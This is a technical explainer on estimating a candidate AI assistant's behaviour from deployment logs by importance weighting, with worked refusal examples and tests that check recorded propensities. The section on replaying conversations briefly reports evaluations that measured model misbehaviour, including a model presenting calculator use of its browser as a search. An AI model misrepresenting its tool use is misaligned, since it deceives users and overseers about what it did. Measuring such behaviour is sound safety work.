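# Checking importance weights by covariate balance before trusting estimates of AI system behaviour from deployment logs

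## How old logs are reweighted to predict a new system's behaviour

Off-policy evaluation uses records of one system's decisions to estimate how another system would perform. An operator of an AI assistant typically logs what users asked, what the assistant did and what the users did next. These logs describe the logging system, the one running at the time, but an operator planning a change wants to know about the candidate system, the one that might replace it. If the logging system made some of its choices at random, the logs include some cases in which it took actions that the candidate would take more often. The operator can give those cases more weight and the others less. The weighted average of the outcomes then estimates what would have happened if the candidate had been running.

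Instead of reweighting logged outcomes, an operator can run a candidate language model on the old inputs and examine its replies. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) compares the two approaches, with a calibrated automatic judge scoring the fresh replies. But no user receives those replies, so nobody can observe whether they would have led someone to complain or give up. Without a live trial, the logs are the only record of such outcomes, and the accuracy of the estimate depends on the weights.

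### Ten log entries by hand

For example, an assistant might refuse plain requests at random with probability 0.2 and borderline requests with probability 0.6. A stricter candidate would refuse them with probabilities 0.4 and 0.9. The operator wants to know what share of users would give up on their task under the candidate.

In each log entry, the action is the assistant's choice, here to answer or to refuse. The history is everything before the action, including the current input; here that is just the type of request. The propensity is the logging system's probability of taking the logged action, given the history, so a plain request has a propensity of 0.8 if it was answered and 0.2 if it was refused. The weight ratio is the candidate's probability of the same action divided by the propensity. Ten invented entries show the calculation.

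| Entry | Request | Action | Propensity | Candidate's probability | Weight ratio | Gave up (1 = yes) | Ratio × outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | plain | answered | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | plain | answered | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | plain | answered | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | plain | answered | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 5 | plain | refused | 0.2 | 0.4 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
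| 6 | borderline | answered | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | borderline | answered | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 8 | borderline | refused | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 9 | borderline | refused | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | borderline | refused | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Total | | | | | 10 | 5 | 6 |

Five of the ten users gave up under the logging system, a rate of 50%. The last column adds up to 6, so the estimated rate for the candidate is 6/10, or 60%.

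Outcome rates for each kind of request and response give the same figure. Among users with plain requests, a quarter of those who got an answer gave up, as did the one user the assistant refused. A candidate that answers 60% of plain requests and refuses 40% would lose 0.6 × 0.25 + 0.4 × 1 = 55% of those users. For borderline requests the sum is 0.1 × 1/2 + 0.9 × 2/3 = 65%, and the average of the two is 60%. This method needs a separate outcome rate for every kind of history, which is unworkable when the histories are conversations and hardly any two are alike, whereas the weighted average needs only two probabilities for each log entry.

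Reweighting also makes the estimate less stable. Entry 5 is the only refused plain request and counts double, so the estimate would have been 40% if that user had persevered. Dudík, Erhan and colleagues (2015), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization*, trace the large variance of such estimates to this situation, in which the old system had a small probability of taking an action that the new system favours. The weights in the table add up to exactly ten only because the refusals occur in exactly their expected proportions. In real logs the total varies, and many analysts divide by the sum of the weights instead of the number of entries. Precup, Sutton and Singh (2000), in *Eligibility Traces for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, note that this version is slightly biased in any finite sample but converges to the right answer and is often more stable in practice.

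### Why the weighted average is unbiased

Write p(h) for the share of histories of kind h, b(a | h) for the logging system's probability of action a in that history, c(a | h) for the candidate's, and m(h, a) for the average outcome that follows. Sum over all histories and actions. The expected value of the weighted average is then

Σ p(h) · b(a | h) · (c(a | h) / b(a | h)) · m(h, a)

= Σ p(h) · c(a | h) · m(h, a),

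and the second line is the average outcome under the candidate. The logging system's probability cancels. Uehara, Shi and Kallus (2022), in *A Review of Off-Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning*, state this identity as a theorem and list the conditions it needs. "Unbiased" is a claim about the average over many repetitions of the logging. A single estimate can still be a long way out, as entry 5 showed.

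Most assistants make more than one choice. A session is one conversation or task, and a turn is one input followed by one action. The probability of a whole session s is a long product in which the user's contributions (the first input, then each reaction) alternate with the system's. Replacing the logging system by the candidate changes only the system's factors. So when L(s) is the probability of the session under the logging system, C(s) its probability under the candidate, and r₁ to rₙ the weight ratios of its turns, the user's factors drop out of the quotient:

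C(s) / L(s) = r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ = W(s)

Σ L(s) · W(s) · Y(s) = Σ C(s) · Y(s),

where Y(s) is the outcome of the session. W is the cumulative weight. If the assistant above refuses a plain request and then a borderline one, the session has a cumulative weight of 2 × 1.5 = 3; if it answers both, the weight is 0.75 × 0.25, or about 0.19. The operator needs no model of how users react, since their reactions are already in the logs in the right proportions for each course of action. Precup and colleagues add a refinement: an outcome observed at the third turn needs only the first three ratios, because nothing the system does later can alter it.

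### What has to be true

Reweighting divides by the propensity, so the logging system must have had a nonzero probability of taking every action the candidate might take, in every history the candidate might encounter. This condition is called overlap. If the logging system never refuses plain requests, the logs do not show how users respond to such refusals, and reweighting cannot recover the missing data.

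Exchangeability is the condition that, given the recorded history, nothing else influenced both the action and the outcome. It holds by construction when the operator draws the action at random from probabilities that depend only on the recorded context, as Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026) note in *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*. The condition is easily violated. Wang's lecture slides, *Off-policy Learning in Theory and in the Wild*, mention human operators who overrule the system and promotions that somebody switches on ad hoc. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (2026) covers a more thorough violation, in which users choose the language model themselves and the traits behind that choice also affect how they judge the output. In a session, the condition must hold at every turn, given all earlier inputs and actions. Li, Resa and Zubizarreta (2025) call this sequential ignorability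 in *Adaptive Orthogonalization for Stable Estimation of the Effects of Time-Varying Treatments*.

Users must also respond to an action in the same way whichever system produced it. This condition appears in the algebra as a single m(h, a) for both systems, and Dudík and colleagues write it as a distribution of rewards that does not change. It is harder to meet for an assistant than it looks, because the label "refusal" covers many different texts. If the candidate refuses more courteously than the logging system did, the logged reactions were responses to a different action.

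Finally, one session must not affect another. Rosenbaum and Rubin (1983), in *The central role of the propensity score in observational studies*, give the example of patients who compete for resources, so that treating one changes how another responds. With assistants, the same problem would arise if users traded workarounds on a forum, or if someone who was refused in the morning opened a new session that afternoon already annoyed.

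### Covariate balance with one treatment

All this assumes that the propensities are correct. Often the operator did not record them and has to estimate them. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025), for example, used a fitted model in place of the logging system's probabilities. Any error in that model leads to errors in the weights. Epidemiologists nearly always have to estimate propensities, because no one records the probability that a doctor will prescribe a drug. They check the resulting weights without using the outcomes.

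*Marginal Structural Models and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (Robins, Hernan and Brumback, 2000) illustrates reweighting with 500 hypothetical patients. Of these, 400 have a certain risk factor, and doctors treat 360 of them but only 50 of the other 100. The risk factor is a covariate, a measured feature of the history. It is present in 88% of treated patients (360 of 410) but only 44% of untreated ones (40 of 90), so comparing the two groups directly is unfair. To correct this, each patient gets a weight of one divided by the propensity, which is the chance of receiving the treatment they did. Among patients with the risk factor, the 360 treated had a 0.9 chance of their treatment and count as 400, while the 40 untreated had a 0.1 chance and also count as 400. Patients without the risk factor had an even chance either way, so the 50 treated and 50 untreated each count as 100. After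 weighting, 80% of both groups have the risk factor, as in the whole population, and the difference in outcome risk between them changes from −0.40 to −0.32, which is the true effect in the example.

Covariate balance is this agreement: after correct weighting by inverse propensities, covariates that precede an action have the same distribution whichever action the system took. The reason is the earlier cancellation again. For any covariate x(h), the weighted records with action a contribute

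Σ p(h) · b(a | h) · (1 / b(a | h)) · x(h) = Σ p(h) · x(h),

and the action has disappeared from the right-hand side. If the weighted groups differ by more than chance allows, something is wrong with the propensities or with overlap. Robins and colleagues give a case of the latter. They change the example so that all 400 patients with the risk factor go untreated. The true effect is still −0.32, but the weighted estimate shifts to −0.24 with nothing in the arithmetic to give the error away. Balance does give it away: the risk factor is now present in none of the weighted treated patients and 80% of the untreated ones. A cause that nobody measured, on the other hand, can stay unbalanced without any trace in the check.

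The ten log entries pass the balance check. Borderline requests make up three of the four refusals and two of the six answers, but exactly half of each group after weighting by inverse propensity. The check should use inverse propensities, not the weight ratios, because it tests only the denominator of those ratios. With the ratios, borderline requests make up 69% of the refusals and 14% of the answers. That imbalance is correct, because the candidate refuses borderline requests more often than other requests.

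### Treatments that vary over time

Repeated treatments are harder to analyse than a single treatment. *Making fair comparisons in pregnancy medication safety studies*, an overview of methods, uses antidepressants as an example. Taking the drug early in pregnancy affects a woman's later depressive symptoms, which then affect whether she keeps taking it. If analysts ignore the symptoms, they compare women who differ in how ill they are. Comparing only women with equal symptoms avoids this, but it removes any effect the earlier doses had through those symptoms. Robins and colleagues show that it can even create an association between the drug and the outcome when the drug has no effect, if the symptoms and the outcome share an unmeasured cause. They instead use the symptoms to calculate the weights and leave them out of the outcome comparison.

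The choice of covariates to adjust for can reverse a conclusion. Hernán, Brumback and Robins (2000), in *Marginal Structural Models to Estimate the Causal Effect of Zidovudine*, studied 2,178 HIV-positive men, some of whom started the drug zidovudine. A man's count of CD4 cells, a type of immune cell, helped to predict whether he would start the drug, and the drug affected his later counts. Before any adjustment, men on the drug died at 3.6 times the rate of the others. Adjusting for differences at the start of follow-up lowered the ratio to 2.3, and also weighting for the covariates that changed over time lowered it to 0.7. The drug then appeared to reduce deaths rather than increase them, provided that the recorded covariates captured everything relevant to both treatment and survival.

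A refusal can frustrate a user, and the frustration shows in the wording of the next message. That wording may make another refusal more likely, for example if a filter treats hostile language as a warning sign. Frustrated users also give up more often. The cumulative weight handles this correctly if each propensity takes the whole history into account. Sessions with an early refusal gain weight under a stricter candidate, so the weighted logs should contain more frustrated users than the raw logs. Balance must therefore be checked separately at each turn, among sessions with the same earlier actions. This feedback from a system's actions to its later inputs also causes other failures.

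### Two traditions, one quantity

Both traditions descend from survey statistics. In 1952, Horvitz and Thompson weighted sampled units by the inverse of their probability of selection. Rosenbaum and Rubin named the propensity score and defined it as the probability of treatment given the observed covariates. They proved that treated and untreated people with the same score have the same distribution of those covariates, and they recommended matching or grouping people by score. Robins and colleagues objected that these procedures do not extend easily to treatments that vary over time. Their marginal structural models, which describe the average outcome that would follow each possible course of treatment, use the product of inverse probabilities over time. In the same year, Precup and colleagues brought importance sampling to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning concerned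 with sequences of decisions. Importance sampling was already an established technique for estimating averages under one distribution from samples of another. Precup and colleagues called the logging system the behaviour policy and the candidate the target policy.

Uehara and colleagues describe the objectives of the two fields as "essentially the same" and note that researchers in one often don't know of work in the other. Differences in vocabulary explain some of this. In medicine, a dynamic treatment regime is a rule that picks the next treatment from the patient's record so far, which Dudík and colleagues equate with a policy. Wang derives the average effect of a treatment as a special case of off-policy evaluation. The two fields also use the same weights. If a candidate always takes one action, the weight ratio is one divided by the propensity where the logging system took that action,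 and zero elsewhere. Epidemiologists also weight a patient on a given treatment by one divided by the propensity.

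## Choosing which decision to weight and recording its probability

An operator can measure how often a candidate would refuse plain requests by replaying the logged inputs and counting the refusals. Finding out how a candidate would reply, as in this example, doesn't require importance weights.

### When replaying old inputs is enough

OpenAI described such "production evaluations" in December 2025 and has since tested them on a large scale. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, pick user messages at random from recent ChatGPT conversations, delete everything after each one and have the candidate model write the next reply. An automatic grader checks each reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about tool use. The share of bad replies is the forecast, and the same grader checks real traffic after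 release for comparison.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports tests covering about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. Half the forecasts were within a factor of 1.5 of the real rate. When the rate of a type of forbidden content changed by at least that factor, replay predicted the direction in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 for prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before. But for GPT-5.4 the forecasts were no better overall than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue. One forecast was that the model would use its browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies. The real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher.

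Williams and colleagues separated errors caused by the test environment from errors caused by using an older model's conversations. They ran GPT-5.4 on its own conversations, where any gap from the real rate must come from the environment, and compared the result with GPT-5.4 run on conversations from its predecessor, GPT-5.2. The environment caused most of the large errors. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. The older conversations therefore worked quite well for a similar new model, but the researchers warn against expecting this when a model gains new tools or abilities.

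Agents are harder to replay because the files and websites their tools act on have since changed. Williams and colleagues had another language model imitate the tools' responses for about 120,000 internal coding sessions. When that model had access to the original session and the code as it stood at the time, among other aids, the simulated session passed for the real one in 49.5% of two-way comparisons, up from 11.6% without these aids. OpenAI now uses the method for releases. Its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that, in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, the model received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor.

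This applies only to a single reply. Suppose the logging system refused a request and the user wrote "Why not?" If the candidate answers the request instead, "Why not?" no longer fits, and we don't know what the user would have written. Even one replayed reply can mislead late in a session because the logging system's earlier replies shaped the history before it. An operator who knows the propensities can correct for this by giving each replayed history the cumulative weight of its earlier turns. When the outcome is the user's reaction, or anything later in the session, the logged action itself needs a weight.

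### From single tokens to whole system prompts

The operator then has to decide what counts as an action. It could be each token (a word or piece of a word) that the model writes, the whole reply, the type of reply, or a choice that someone made before the model wrote anything.

| Unit | Possible actions | Source of the propensity | What overlap requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token | The vocabulary, often 100,000 or more | Recorded during generation | Any token the candidate might write was possible at that point |
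| Whole reply | Practically unlimited | Product of the token probabilities | Any text the candidate might write was possible |
| Category of reply | A handful | Repeated sampling, or a deliberate random draw | Each category the candidate uses was possible in that history |
| System prompt | The prompts in rotation | The operator's random draw | The candidate's prompt was in the rotation |
| Routing choice | The models available | The router's random draw | The router sometimes chose each model the candidate would choose |

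The first two rows lead to the same weight. If the outcome follows the whole reply, the weight is the product of the ratios for all the reply's tokens. *Importance Sampling Done Right with Off-Policy Data in Fully-Utilized LLM RL Systems* (Tong, Li and Sheng, 2026) gives the full formula. If the model reasons before it replies, the product must include the reasoning tokens too. The product soon becomes extreme. If the candidate's probability is 2% higher for each of 300 tokens, the reply has a weight of about 380. Overlap may hold in theory even when the logs contain almost nothing that the candidate would have written.

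Weighting by category makes the weights more stable than weighting by exact text. Suppose the logging system answers a plain request with a curt refusal 15% of the time and a courteous one 5% of the time, while the candidate's figures are 10% and 30%. Weighting by text gives curt refusals a ratio of 0.67 and courteous ones a ratio of 6. Weighting by category gives every refusal a ratio of 0.4/0.2 = 2, which is the average of the text ratios over the logged refusals (0.75 × 0.67 + 0.25 × 6). Uneven weights reduce the effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. It is roughly the number of unweighted records that would give an equally precise estimate. For 100 refusals, it is 100 with the category weight and 43 with the text weights.

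The category weight is more stable, but it can bias the estimate if users care about tone. Suppose all users give up after a curt refusal and 60% give up after a courteous one. Of the users the candidate refuses, 70% would give up, and the text weights recover this figure. The category weight gives 90% because it keeps the logging system's mix of curt and courteous refusals. Splitting the category into curt and courteous refusals would fix this, but only if someone has noticed that tone matters.

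A category also has no recorded probability unless the operator chose it by a separate random draw. Otherwise, someone has to estimate the probability by running the logging system many times on the same history and counting how often the category occurs. Ten refusals in 50 runs give an estimated propensity of 0.2, with a standard error of about 0.06. If the candidate refuses 40% of the time, the estimated ratio is 2, but propensities within one standard error of the estimate give ratios from 1.6 to 2.8.

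System prompts and routing choices avoid most of these difficulties. If the operator picks one of two prompts at random, with equal probability, at the start of each session, the propensity is exactly 0.5 and each session has one ratio, however long it lasts. The operator can then use the logs to estimate how a new rule for assigning the prompts would work, such as giving the longer prompt only to new users. To evaluate a third prompt, the operator has to go back to weighting the replies, because that prompt's propensity was zero. It generally makes sense to weight the coarsest decision that still captures the difference between the two systems.

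### Why the recorded probability can be wrong

A language model first computes a probability for every possible next token, and the sampling settings then change these probabilities. Suppose three tokens start at 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A temperature of 0.5 squares these numbers and rescales them to 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. Top-p sampling with a limit of 0.9 then keeps the most likely tokens until their total reaches 0.9, and rescales again. Here it keeps the first two, so the final probabilities are 0.8, 0.2 and 0.

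If the log contains the original probability of 0.3 for the second token and the candidate's probability is 0.4, the operator computes a ratio of 1.33 instead of the correct 2. The error with the third token is harder to notice. Its original probability of 0.1 suggests that overlap holds, but the logging system could never have produced that token. The candidate's probabilities need the same care, because its settings may rule out a token that appears in the logs, which would give the whole reply a weight of zero.

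Researchers who train language models by reinforcement learning have studied such errors closely. In their systems, one engine generates text and another recomputes its probabilities for training. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhou and Lan, 2026) lists sampling settings among the causes of mismatch between the two engines' probabilities, and several of the other causes also apply to product logs. Converting text back into tokens can split it differently, so the log should keep the original token IDs. Selecting among replies also changes their probabilities. If an assistant independently writes two drafts, each a refusal with probability 0.2, and sends a refusal only when both drafts refuse, the propensity of a refusal is 0.04.

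### Rounding errors and changing versions

Two engines can give the same token different probabilities even with the same model and settings. *Dynamic Vocabulary Pruning* (2025) traces this to rounding differences that arise because the engines add numbers in different orders, store some of them at different precision and combine operations differently. The average difference in probability is small, but *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) reports differences of up to 1.0 for a single token, which means that one engine gave it a probability near 1 and the other near 0.

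Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, give a formula for the effect on a ratio. Let p be the recomputed probability of a token, q the probability during generation, and ε the difference between their log-odds. Then

p / q = p + (1 − p) · e^ε.

If the odds differ by a factor of two, the ratio is 1.01 for a token with p = 0.99 but 1.9 for one with p = 0.1. Errors therefore matter most for tokens the model was unsure about. Mixture-of-experts models had the largest errors because they pass each token through only some of their subnetworks, and the two engines sometimes selected different ones. In one such model after training, e^ε averaged about 7 and its square about 9 million, so a few tokens accounted for nearly all the variance.

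Yu and colleagues therefore require the probability that the generating engine computed when it sampled the text. The candidate's probability has to be computed later, since the candidate did not write the logged text. This is best done on the engine that would serve the candidate to users because, as *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025) points out, parameters tuned on one engine are not necessarily the best ones on another. An easy test is to treat the logging system as its own candidate. Every ratio should then equal 1, and any other value indicates an error in the records or the scoring.

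Outdated parameters can do more damage than rounding. Li and colleagues trained a small model for 40 steps without correcting for mismatch between the generating engine and the trainer. The model's final accuracy was 46.5% when the two matched, 26.4% when the engine ran at low precision, and 0.2% when the engine kept the parameters from the start of training. Errors compound during training but would not in a single estimate from logs, so these figures are more a warning than a measure of the likely bias. An operator who updates a model during logging still needs to know which version wrote each reply. If the version changed partway through a reply, each token needs the probability from the version that produced it. Tong and colleagues show that the estimate then stays unbiased.

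An operator can also pool logs from several versions. Suppose one version handled 6,000 plain requests and refused 20% of them, while another handled 2,000 and refused 60%. For a candidate that refuses 40%, refusals by the two versions have ratios of 2 and 0.67. If the operator instead divides 0.4 by the average propensity across the pooled requests, 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.3, all 2,400 refusals get a ratio of 1.33. Their effective sample size rises from 1,920 to 2,400. Weighting replies this way requires each reply's probability under every version, so the operator has to keep the old versions.

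### Logging systems that never randomise

Many routers and filters follow fixed rules. If an assistant always refuses borderline requests and always answers plain ones, its propensity is 1 for the action it took on each request and 0 for the alternative, so every inverse-propensity weight equals 1. No other weights could balance the refused and answered requests either, because the two groups have no type of request in common.

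The ten log entries from the earlier example show what happens to the estimate. The candidate's rate of giving up was 60%. If the logging system had followed the fixed rule, with the same outcome rates, the expected weighted average would be

½ × 0.6 × 0.25 + ½ × 0.9 × 2/3 = 37.5%.

The missing 22.5 points come from refusing plain requests and answering borderline ones, neither of which occurs in the logs. Douglas and colleagues derive a general rule for the bias. For each action the logging system never takes, multiply the candidate's probability of taking it by its average outcome, then add up the results. Dividing by the sum of the weights gives 50%, which is still wrong. The only visible sign of the problem is that the weights average 0.75 instead of 1, because the logs lack a quarter of what the candidate would do.

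A language model at temperature zero poses the same problem. Rounding occasionally changes its top choice, but nobody knows how likely that was. Fitting a model that predicts the system's choices from the logs does not help either. If the fitted model lacks the input that determined those choices, it can return plausible propensities, such as 0.7, for choices that involved no chance.

One substitute is to model the outcome and predict it for actions that the system never took, which assumes that the model is accurate where it has no data. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies Under Deterministic Logging Policies* (Tanaka, Kawamura et al., 2026) uses the users' randomness instead of the system's. People who see the same ranked list click on different items, so the weights can use the probability of a click. In experiments on synthetic and real data, this produced much less bias than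 existing methods. The method needs accurate click probabilities for rankings that users have never seen, and the ranking must affect the outcome only through the item clicked. An assistant that offers several drafts might meet these conditions, but one that sends a single reply would not, because the user has nothing to choose between.

### Randomising on purpose

The better solution is to add some randomness before logging starts. Douglas and colleagues work out how much, for single decisions with a yes-or-no outcome. If nothing is known about the candidate or the outcomes, equal probabilities for all actions give the best protection against the worst case. If the operator knows both, the logging probability of each action should be proportional to

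c(a | h) · √m(h, a),

where c is again the candidate's probability and m the average outcome. With several possible candidates, the root mean square of their probabilities takes the place of c. If the candidate always takes one action, the best design is simply to run it.

A better logging design can greatly reduce the amount of data needed. In one of their simulations, where the candidate chose among the ten best of 10,000 items, 1,000 records from a logging system that concentrated on items with high predicted outcomes were as informative as 100,000 from one that chose uniformly. Because predictions of the outcome are never exact, the researchers recommend pulling them towards the average, more strongly when they are noisier.

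Their outcome is something good, such as a user playing a song, so the formula also favours actions that users like. With a harmful outcome, it favours actions that lead to harm more often. For plain requests in the running example, the candidate refuses 40% of the time, and all users give up after a refusal and a quarter after an answer. The formula's terms are 0.4 × 1 for refusing and 0.6 × 0.5 for answering, so the logging system should refuse 57% of the time. During logging, 68% of these users would give up, compared with 40% under the existing system and 55% under the candidate. Few operators would accept this increase for a more precise estimate.

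A simple compromise is to follow the existing system 90% of the time and otherwise choose at random. If the system routes between four models, its usual choice has a propensity of 0.925 and each of the others 0.025. Ten thousand requests then yield about 250 records for each less favoured model, each with an inverse-propensity weight of 40.

Dropping unlikely actions altogether can reduce an estimate's error. In another simulation by Douglas and colleagues, with 100,000 possible actions and 1,000 records, the best design that used only the top-ranked actions had about a fiftieth of the mean squared error of the best softmax design, which gives every action some probability. But the candidate in that simulation also used only top-ranked actions. Dropping actions also rules out the balance check, because covariates cannot balance when an action is impossible in some histories. Sometimes an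 operator should accept that, since nobody should answer dangerous requests at random to improve an estimate. The estimate then covers only the remaining requests, and replay can still show what the candidate would write in the others.

### What to log

For each turn, the log should contain:

- identifiers for the session, turn and user, with the time;
- the complete input as the system received it, including the system prompt, retrieved documents, tool results and any shortening of the conversation;
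- the covariates that the system used, with their values at that moment;
- the actions available and the probability of each, including those not taken;
- the action drawn and the action carried out, with the reason for any difference, such as a filter or a human override;
- the level of the random draw (turn, session or user);
- the version of the model and of the engine, for each part of the reply if either changed;
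- the temperature, top-p limit and other sampling settings;
- the token numbers of the reply and any reasoning, with the probability of each token after all settings took effect;
- the number of drafts and the rule for selecting one;
- the user's reaction and the rest of the session, including sessions that simply stop.

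## Checking the weights when each log entry is a separate decision

A log can contain a propensity for every action and still be wrong, for example because a filter replaced some replies after the system stored their probabilities. An operator can't detect this from a single entry, but thousands of entries show how often each action occurred. The simplest tests compare these frequencies with the recorded propensities. Stronger tests use the importance weights to estimate a quantity the operator already knows. When each entry is a separate decision, the weight is the logged action's probability under the policy being evaluated divided by its recorded propensity.

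### Counting the actions

Li, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *Counterfactual Estimation and Optimization of Click Metrics for Search Engines*, worked on a Microsoft search engine that chose at random which corrected spellings of a query to search for. They describe checking the propensities as "one of the most critical, and sometimes challenging, steps" in this kind of evaluation. Their arithmetic mean test compares the number of times an action occurs with the sum of its recorded propensities. Write q(a | h) for the recorded propensity and, as before, b(a | h) for the true one. The expected difference per entry is

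Σ p(h) · (b(a | h) − q(a | h)),

which is zero if the records are right. The assistant in the earlier example refuses plain requests with probability 0.2 and borderline ones with probability 0.6. Among 5,000 requests of each kind, the operator should find about 4,000 refusals, with a standard deviation of √(5,000 × 0.2 × 0.8 + 5,000 × 0.6 × 0.4), or about 45. A count of 4,300 would be strong evidence of an error.

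Errors can cancel, however. If the software swapped the two propensities, the expected number of refusals would still be 4,000. Saco (2026), in *Fixed-Horizon Self-Normalized Inference for Adaptive Experiments*, therefore groups the entries by recorded propensity and compares the two rates within each group. After a swap, the system would have refused only 20% of the requests with a recorded propensity of 0.6. Saco warns that the comparison can expose serious errors but cannot certify that a log is correct.

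The harmonic mean test of Li and colleagues also catches the swap. For a chosen action a, each entry contributes 1/q(a | h) if the system took that action and 1/(1 − q(a | h)) if it did not. The expected contribution in a given history is

b/q + (1 − b)/(1 − q),

which equals 2 when b = q. With the swapped propensities, the average is 2.92. The test is sensitive to errors in small propensities, which also do the most damage to the weights. Subtracting 2 and rearranging gives

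(b − q) · (1 − 2q) / (q · (1 − q)),

so the test detects nothing when the recorded propensity is 0.5, whatever the true one is.

Both tests helped Li and colleagues find faults in earlier rounds of data collection. They found no major problems in the final data, about 15 million page views from one week in late 2013. The team also ran another version of the spelling system that week, and the estimates from the log closely matched its live results. Averages that ignored the propensities were much further from those results.

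They also describe a more exact check, in which the system stores the random seed for every choice. Anyone can then repeat the draw and see whether it gives the logged action. If the log records the action the user actually received, this check exposes each override individually.

### Estimating something already known

London and Joachims (2022), in *Control Variate Diagnostics for Detecting Problems in Logged Bandit Feedback*, propose averaging the weight ratios themselves. With correct propensities and overlap, the expected value is

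Σ p(h) · b(a | h) · (c(a | h) / q(a | h)) = Σ p(h) · c(a | h) = 1

for any candidate. The mean weight is in effect the estimate of an outcome that always equals 1. It requires only the propensity of the action taken, whereas the arithmetic and harmonic tests need the chosen action's probability even in entries where the system did something else.

London and Joachims also derive the bias that wrong propensities cause in the estimated outcome:

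Σ p(h) · c(a | h) · m(h, a) · (b(a | h) / q(a | h) − 1).

If m is always 1, this is how far the mean weight is from 1. But real outcomes vary, so errors that cancel in the mean weight may not cancel in the estimate. In one of their examples, the recorded propensities of three actions are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, and the true ones are 0.05, 0.15 and 0.8. For a candidate that chooses uniformly, the mean weight is (0.5 + 1.5 + 1)/3 = 1, even though two of the three recorded propensities are wrong.

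The mean weight can also be far from 1 when the propensities are correct, if the operator trained the candidate on the same log. Suppose every propensity is 0.1, half the entries ended well, and the candidate has memorised the log. It repeats the logged action in the entries that ended well and avoids it in the others. The mean weight is then ½ × 10 = 5.

The action comes after the history and cannot change any feature of it, so the candidate would meet the same covariates as the logging system. The average of the weight ratio times a covariate x(h) should therefore equal the plain average of x(h), which gives a second check on the weights. The proof is the same as for the mean weight, with x(h) as an extra factor on both sides.

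This test can catch errors that the mean weight misses. Suppose the log contains the refusal probabilities of an outdated version, 0.2 for plain requests and 0.6 for borderline ones, when the true ones were 0.3 and 0.5. The candidate refuses with probabilities 0.4 and 0.9. The mean weight for plain requests is

0.6 × 0.7/0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3/0.2 = 1.125,

and for borderline requests it is

0.1 × 0.5/0.4 + 0.9 × 0.5/0.6 = 0.875.

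When half the requests are borderline, the weights average exactly 1 and the number of refusals matches the number expected from the records. But borderline requests make up 44% of the total weight instead of 50%, and the estimated share of users who give up is 64.7% instead of the true 60%. Dividing by the sum of the weights doesn't change the estimate, because the weights already average 1.

### Testing each action separately

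Even a full set of covariates fails if the candidate's probabilities equal the recorded ones. Suppose a router should send each request to one of two models with equal probability, and the log records 0.5 every time. In fact, the second model times out on 40% of the requests it gets, and the first model takes over. The true probabilities are 0.7 and 0.3. The candidate is a router that also splits requests evenly but has no timeouts. Every weight ratio is 0.5/0.5 = 1, so the mean weight and all the weighted covariate means are correct. If the first model produces a bad outcome 10% of the time and the second 2%, the estimate is

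0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 2% = 7.6%,

but the candidate's true rate is 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 2% = 6%.

The remedy is to run the test once for each action, using a candidate that always takes that action. For action a, an entry contributes 1/q(a | h) if the system took that action and zero otherwise, and the average should be 1. In the example, the average is 0.7/0.5 = 1.4 for the first model and 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 for the second. The harmonic mean test misses the error because it checks only the sum of these averages, which is 2, as it should be. The arithmetic mean test would also have found this error, since the first model handled 70% of the requests instead of 50%.

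It would not have found a similar error that depends on the request. Suppose half the requests are short and half long, and someone has added a rule that sends 70% of short requests to the first model and 70% of long ones to the second, while the log still records 0.5. Each model then handles half the requests overall, and the test by action gives 1 for both. Only a combination of action and covariate reveals the problem. For any action a and covariate x(h), the expected average is

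Σ p(h) · b(a | h) · (1 / q(a | h)) · x(h),

which equals the plain average of x(h) if the propensities are right. Long requests should contribute 0.5 for each model, but they contribute 0.3 for the first and 0.7 for the second. If each model produces bad outcomes for 2% of the requests that the rule favours it for and 10% of the others, the estimate for an even split is 4.4% instead of 6%.

| Test | Correct value | Outdated propensities | Timeouts | Rule based on length |
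|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic: share of refusals, or of requests to the first model | as recorded | 40% (recorded: 40%) | 70% (recorded: 50%) | 50% (recorded: 50%) |
| Harmonic | 2 | 2.23 | 2 | 2 |
| Mean weight | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Weighted share of borderline or long requests | 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| By action | 1 and 1 | 1.17 and 1.06 | 1.4 and 0.6 | 1 and 1 |
| By action, with the covariate | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.42 and 0.63 | 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.3 and 0.7 |
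| Estimated outcome (truth) | | 64.7% (60%) | 7.6% (6%) | 4.4% (6%) |

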